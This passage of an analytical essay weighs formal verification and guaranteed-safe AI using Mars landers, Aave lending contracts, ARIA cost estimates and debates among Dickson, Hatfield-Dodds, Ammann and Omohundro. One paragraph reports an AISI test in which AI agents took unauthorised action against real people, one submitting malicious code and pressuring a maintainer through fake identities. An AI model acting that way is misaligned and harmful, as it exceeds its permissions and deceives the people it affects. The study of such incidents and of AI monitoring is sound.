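Andrew Dickson, whose essay prompted the argument about the unknown flaw in a MySQL server, also uses this example. Dickson says PropCheck verified the lander's software, which is more than Hupcey and Campbell report, but this does not affect the main point. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. These figures are a poor guide to a modern lander because many of the missions were decades old, but they suggest how much of the risk lies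 outside the code.

### Operators and targets of persuasion

People caused part of Aave's problem too. Nobody had updated the reference rate for over a year, so it needed to rise by 6.1% at once. The true rate changes by less than 0.1% a week, so with regular updates the 3% limit would never have mattered. An exact model of the contract includes the outdated rate but not the people who should have updated it.

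Operators' choices also mattered in a July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff gave AI agents a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on so the agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

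No agent broke out of its sandbox, and internet access was permitted, so even a flawless proof of the sandbox would have prevented none of this. A proof that only maintainers can approve changes to the project would not have helped either, because if the maintainer had given in, the malicious code would have been properly approved.

### How much of the damage is purely technical?

ARIA estimates that pure-cyber attacks cause 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, which suggests an upper limit on the damage verified software could prevent. The estimate is weakly supported because ARIA cites two annual reports on security incidents, one from Google Cloud and one from Verizon, but does not show how it derived the figure from them.

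If ARIA used a share of incidents as a share of cost, the result could be far off. Suppose four attacks in ten are purely technical and cost £1 million each, while the other six rely on deception and cost £5 million each. The technical attacks make up 40% of the incidents but only 12% of the cost. If the two costs were swapped, they would make up 77% of the cost.

The total is also rough. ARIA starts from a European Commission estimate of £5 trillion for 2020, double the 2015 figure, and makes what it calls a naive projection of another doubling to £10 trillion by 2025. A share of 30–40% would be £3–4 trillion a year, though ARIA claims only that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion.

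Even with an accurate share, we would not know how much damage verification would prevent, because many attacks combine methods. For example, an attacker might get an employee's password with a fake email and then use a software flaw to take over the whole server. This attack relies on phishing, so it is not pure cyber by ARIA's definition, yet verified software might stop the second step. Attackers who can no longer find flaws may also put more effort into deceiving people, which would offset some of the benefit of verification.

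### Every response a person might make

A specification about outcomes often depends on what people do next. Dalrymple and colleagues propose nondeterminism here, since a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check every combination. For one person with a set of behaviours H, an output o is acceptable only if

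for every h in H, the outcome of o and h is safe

This can work well when software restricts what people can do. Suppose an Aave borrower has $100 of collateral and a debt of $80, and a liquidator may take the value of the debt plus 5%, or $84. The model allows two behaviours:

- **A liquidator acts:** the collateral is enough unless its price has fallen by more than 16%.
- **Nobody acts:** the collateral still covers the debt unless its price has fallen by more than 20%.

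A proof that covers both behaviours guarantees that the lenders lose nothing if the price falls by up to 16% at once, so nobody has to predict what liquidators will do. *Formal Verification of Aave V3 Liquidation Boundaries*, an individual's post on Aave's forum, applied the Z3 solver to one real market and put the limit at about 15%. It estimates that the largest past price fall within a single block (one batch of transactions) was about 12%.

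The guarantee is still narrow because the model leaves out price falls spread over several blocks, liquidators who repay only part of a debt, and knock-on effects between markets. In October 2025, when the largest price fall in one block was again about 12%, Aave lost about $500,000 on bad loans, though not necessarily in this market.

Advice is much harder to cover, because no software limits what a reader does with it. Suppose a sandboxed AI answers customers' questions, and one customer asks how to replace a blown fuse. The specification is that the customer does not get an electric shock. The AI can do one of three things:

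- **Instruct:** "Switch off the power at the main switch, then change the fuse."
- **Refer:** "Call an electrician."
- **Stay silent.**

What passes depends on the set of behaviours:

| What the customer may do | Outputs that pass | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reply exactly, or do nothing | All three | Customers who skip a step |
| The same, or skip a step | Refer, stay silent | Customers who attempt the job without instructions |
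| Anything at all | None | Nothing |

In the last row, even sending no reply fails the specification, because the customer may open the fuse box with the power on anyway. We could change the specification to count only shocks that would not have happened without the reply. Sending no reply would then pass, but "Call an electrician" would still fail, because the model includes a customer who responds to those words by touching a live wire. The same problem arises with a stranger's server that might break down when it receives a greeting.

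In the first row, the useful answer is allowed only if we assume that customers never make the most likely mistake. Including that mistake, as in the second row, rules the answer out. To choose between the rows, a company has to look beyond the proof, for example to evidence about real customers.

The company could use probabilities instead. If at most one customer in 1,000 skips the step, it should expect no more than ten out of 10,000 to skip it. But the AI chooses the wording, which affects what people do, so a rate measured with earlier replies may not apply to new ones. This is a serious weakness if the AI might be trying to manipulate its readers.

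Another option is a weaker specification that requires only that every set of instructions start by telling the customer to switch off the power. Compliance is easy to prove from the text of the reply. The requirement would probably prevent some accidents, but proving that a reply meets it would not prove that anyone is safe.

Where possible, it is better to change the equipment. If the fuse box cuts the power whenever someone opens it, a customer can skip the first step without getting a shock. The safety argument then depends on the switch inside the box, which engineers can test much more thoroughly than they can test customers' behavior.

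To limit an AI's ability to persuade people, Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests restricting it to problems with a single right answer. If one proof shows that an answer is correct and another shows that no other answer is, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of its own choosing. This approach suits a calculation or a fully specified design problem, but not instructions for changing a fuse, which can be written correctly in many ways.

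### Does the framework only move the problem?

Critics and supporters of guaranteed-safe AI disagree most about how far it can go beyond software. Dickson argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, not about the world. Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make anything dangerous. The proof covers the design, so the laboratory also has to know that its machine matches that design, with no manufacturing defects or hidden additions. Anyone can recheck the proof, but confirming the match takes physical inspections for as long as the machine is in use.

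Dickson also points out that nobody has produced a proof that a drone cannot crash, though one would be worth a lot of money. This is good evidence that such proofs have been impractical so far, but weaker evidence that they will remain so, because AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Dickson, however, expects the modelling to be the difficult part.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. To trust a guarantee, people must be convinced that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this moves the original problem into the model without solving it, and that the effort would be better spent asking directly what might go wrong and why.

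Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows the exact temperature. Dickson had assumed that proving a virus harmless would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes a cruder test, which compares each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and rejects the virus if any pair might let the virus enter a cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

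This is a real answer to the demand for whole-body simulation, although Ammann admits that the full scheme is beyond current abilities. It also covers only one route to harm, which is entry into human cells. A harmless bacterium given a gene for a poison could hurt people without entering their cells.

Ammann adds a safeguard for cases in which the model is wrong. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what actually happens, and a simple backup controller takes over if they differ. The proof then only has to cover the next step or two and show that the backup could still bring the system to safety. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection is a little unfair, because the guarantee is relative to a model and the monitor tests that model. But the safeguard only works if the error shows up in time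 and the damage is reversible, which may be the case for a power grid but not for a virus that has been released.

Steve Omohundro argues that an AI is unlikely to find new physics in ordinary equipment, because physicists' theories agree with experiments at energies up to about 10^11 electron volts, ten billion times the energy of a typical chemical bond. He has applied the same reasoning to proofs about memory chips. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from the laws of physics alone.

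Omohundro's proposal that powerful hardware run only proven code is more practical, because nobody has to predict what the AI will do. For DNA synthesisers, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a machine that cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much smaller claim than that it can never cause harm. If people list the forbidden sequences, checking a request against them is a software problem. The remaining risks are a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed and a machine that does not do what its software commands.

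### Where the two sides agree

Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds, Ammann and Omohundro all support proofs about software. Dickson expects them to help prevent failures in the code that runs power plants and waterworks. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified programs. Ammann argues that securing the world's critical software would be a major achievement even if the method never worked for anything else. Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI.

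Ammann and the critics also disagree less about people than the tone of their argument suggests. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and the critics would largely agree.

Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds still disagree about how much verified software would achieve. Ammann thinks it could end the contest between attackers and defenders. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds lists gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the code and reality, which exist for digital systems too, and warns against treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Rounding was a problem in Aave's code. Certora proved many of its rules only for a simplified version without rounding errors, and also found that rounding could let a user withdraw a small amount without reducing their balance.

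Hatfield-Dodds also rejects the idea that verified tools could replace work on the safety of AI itself. If a company builds an AI that only recommends actions, anyone can write a short loop that queries it for the best next action, carries that action out and repeats. This turns the tool into an agent, and proofs about the tool's code do not show that its recommendations are safe.

Ammann proposes power grids and supply chains as suitable cases outside pure software, because scientists understand them well. Hatfield-Dodds would like to see a working demonstration. ARIA's £20 million call funds only software, so it will not provide a demonstration for the physical world.
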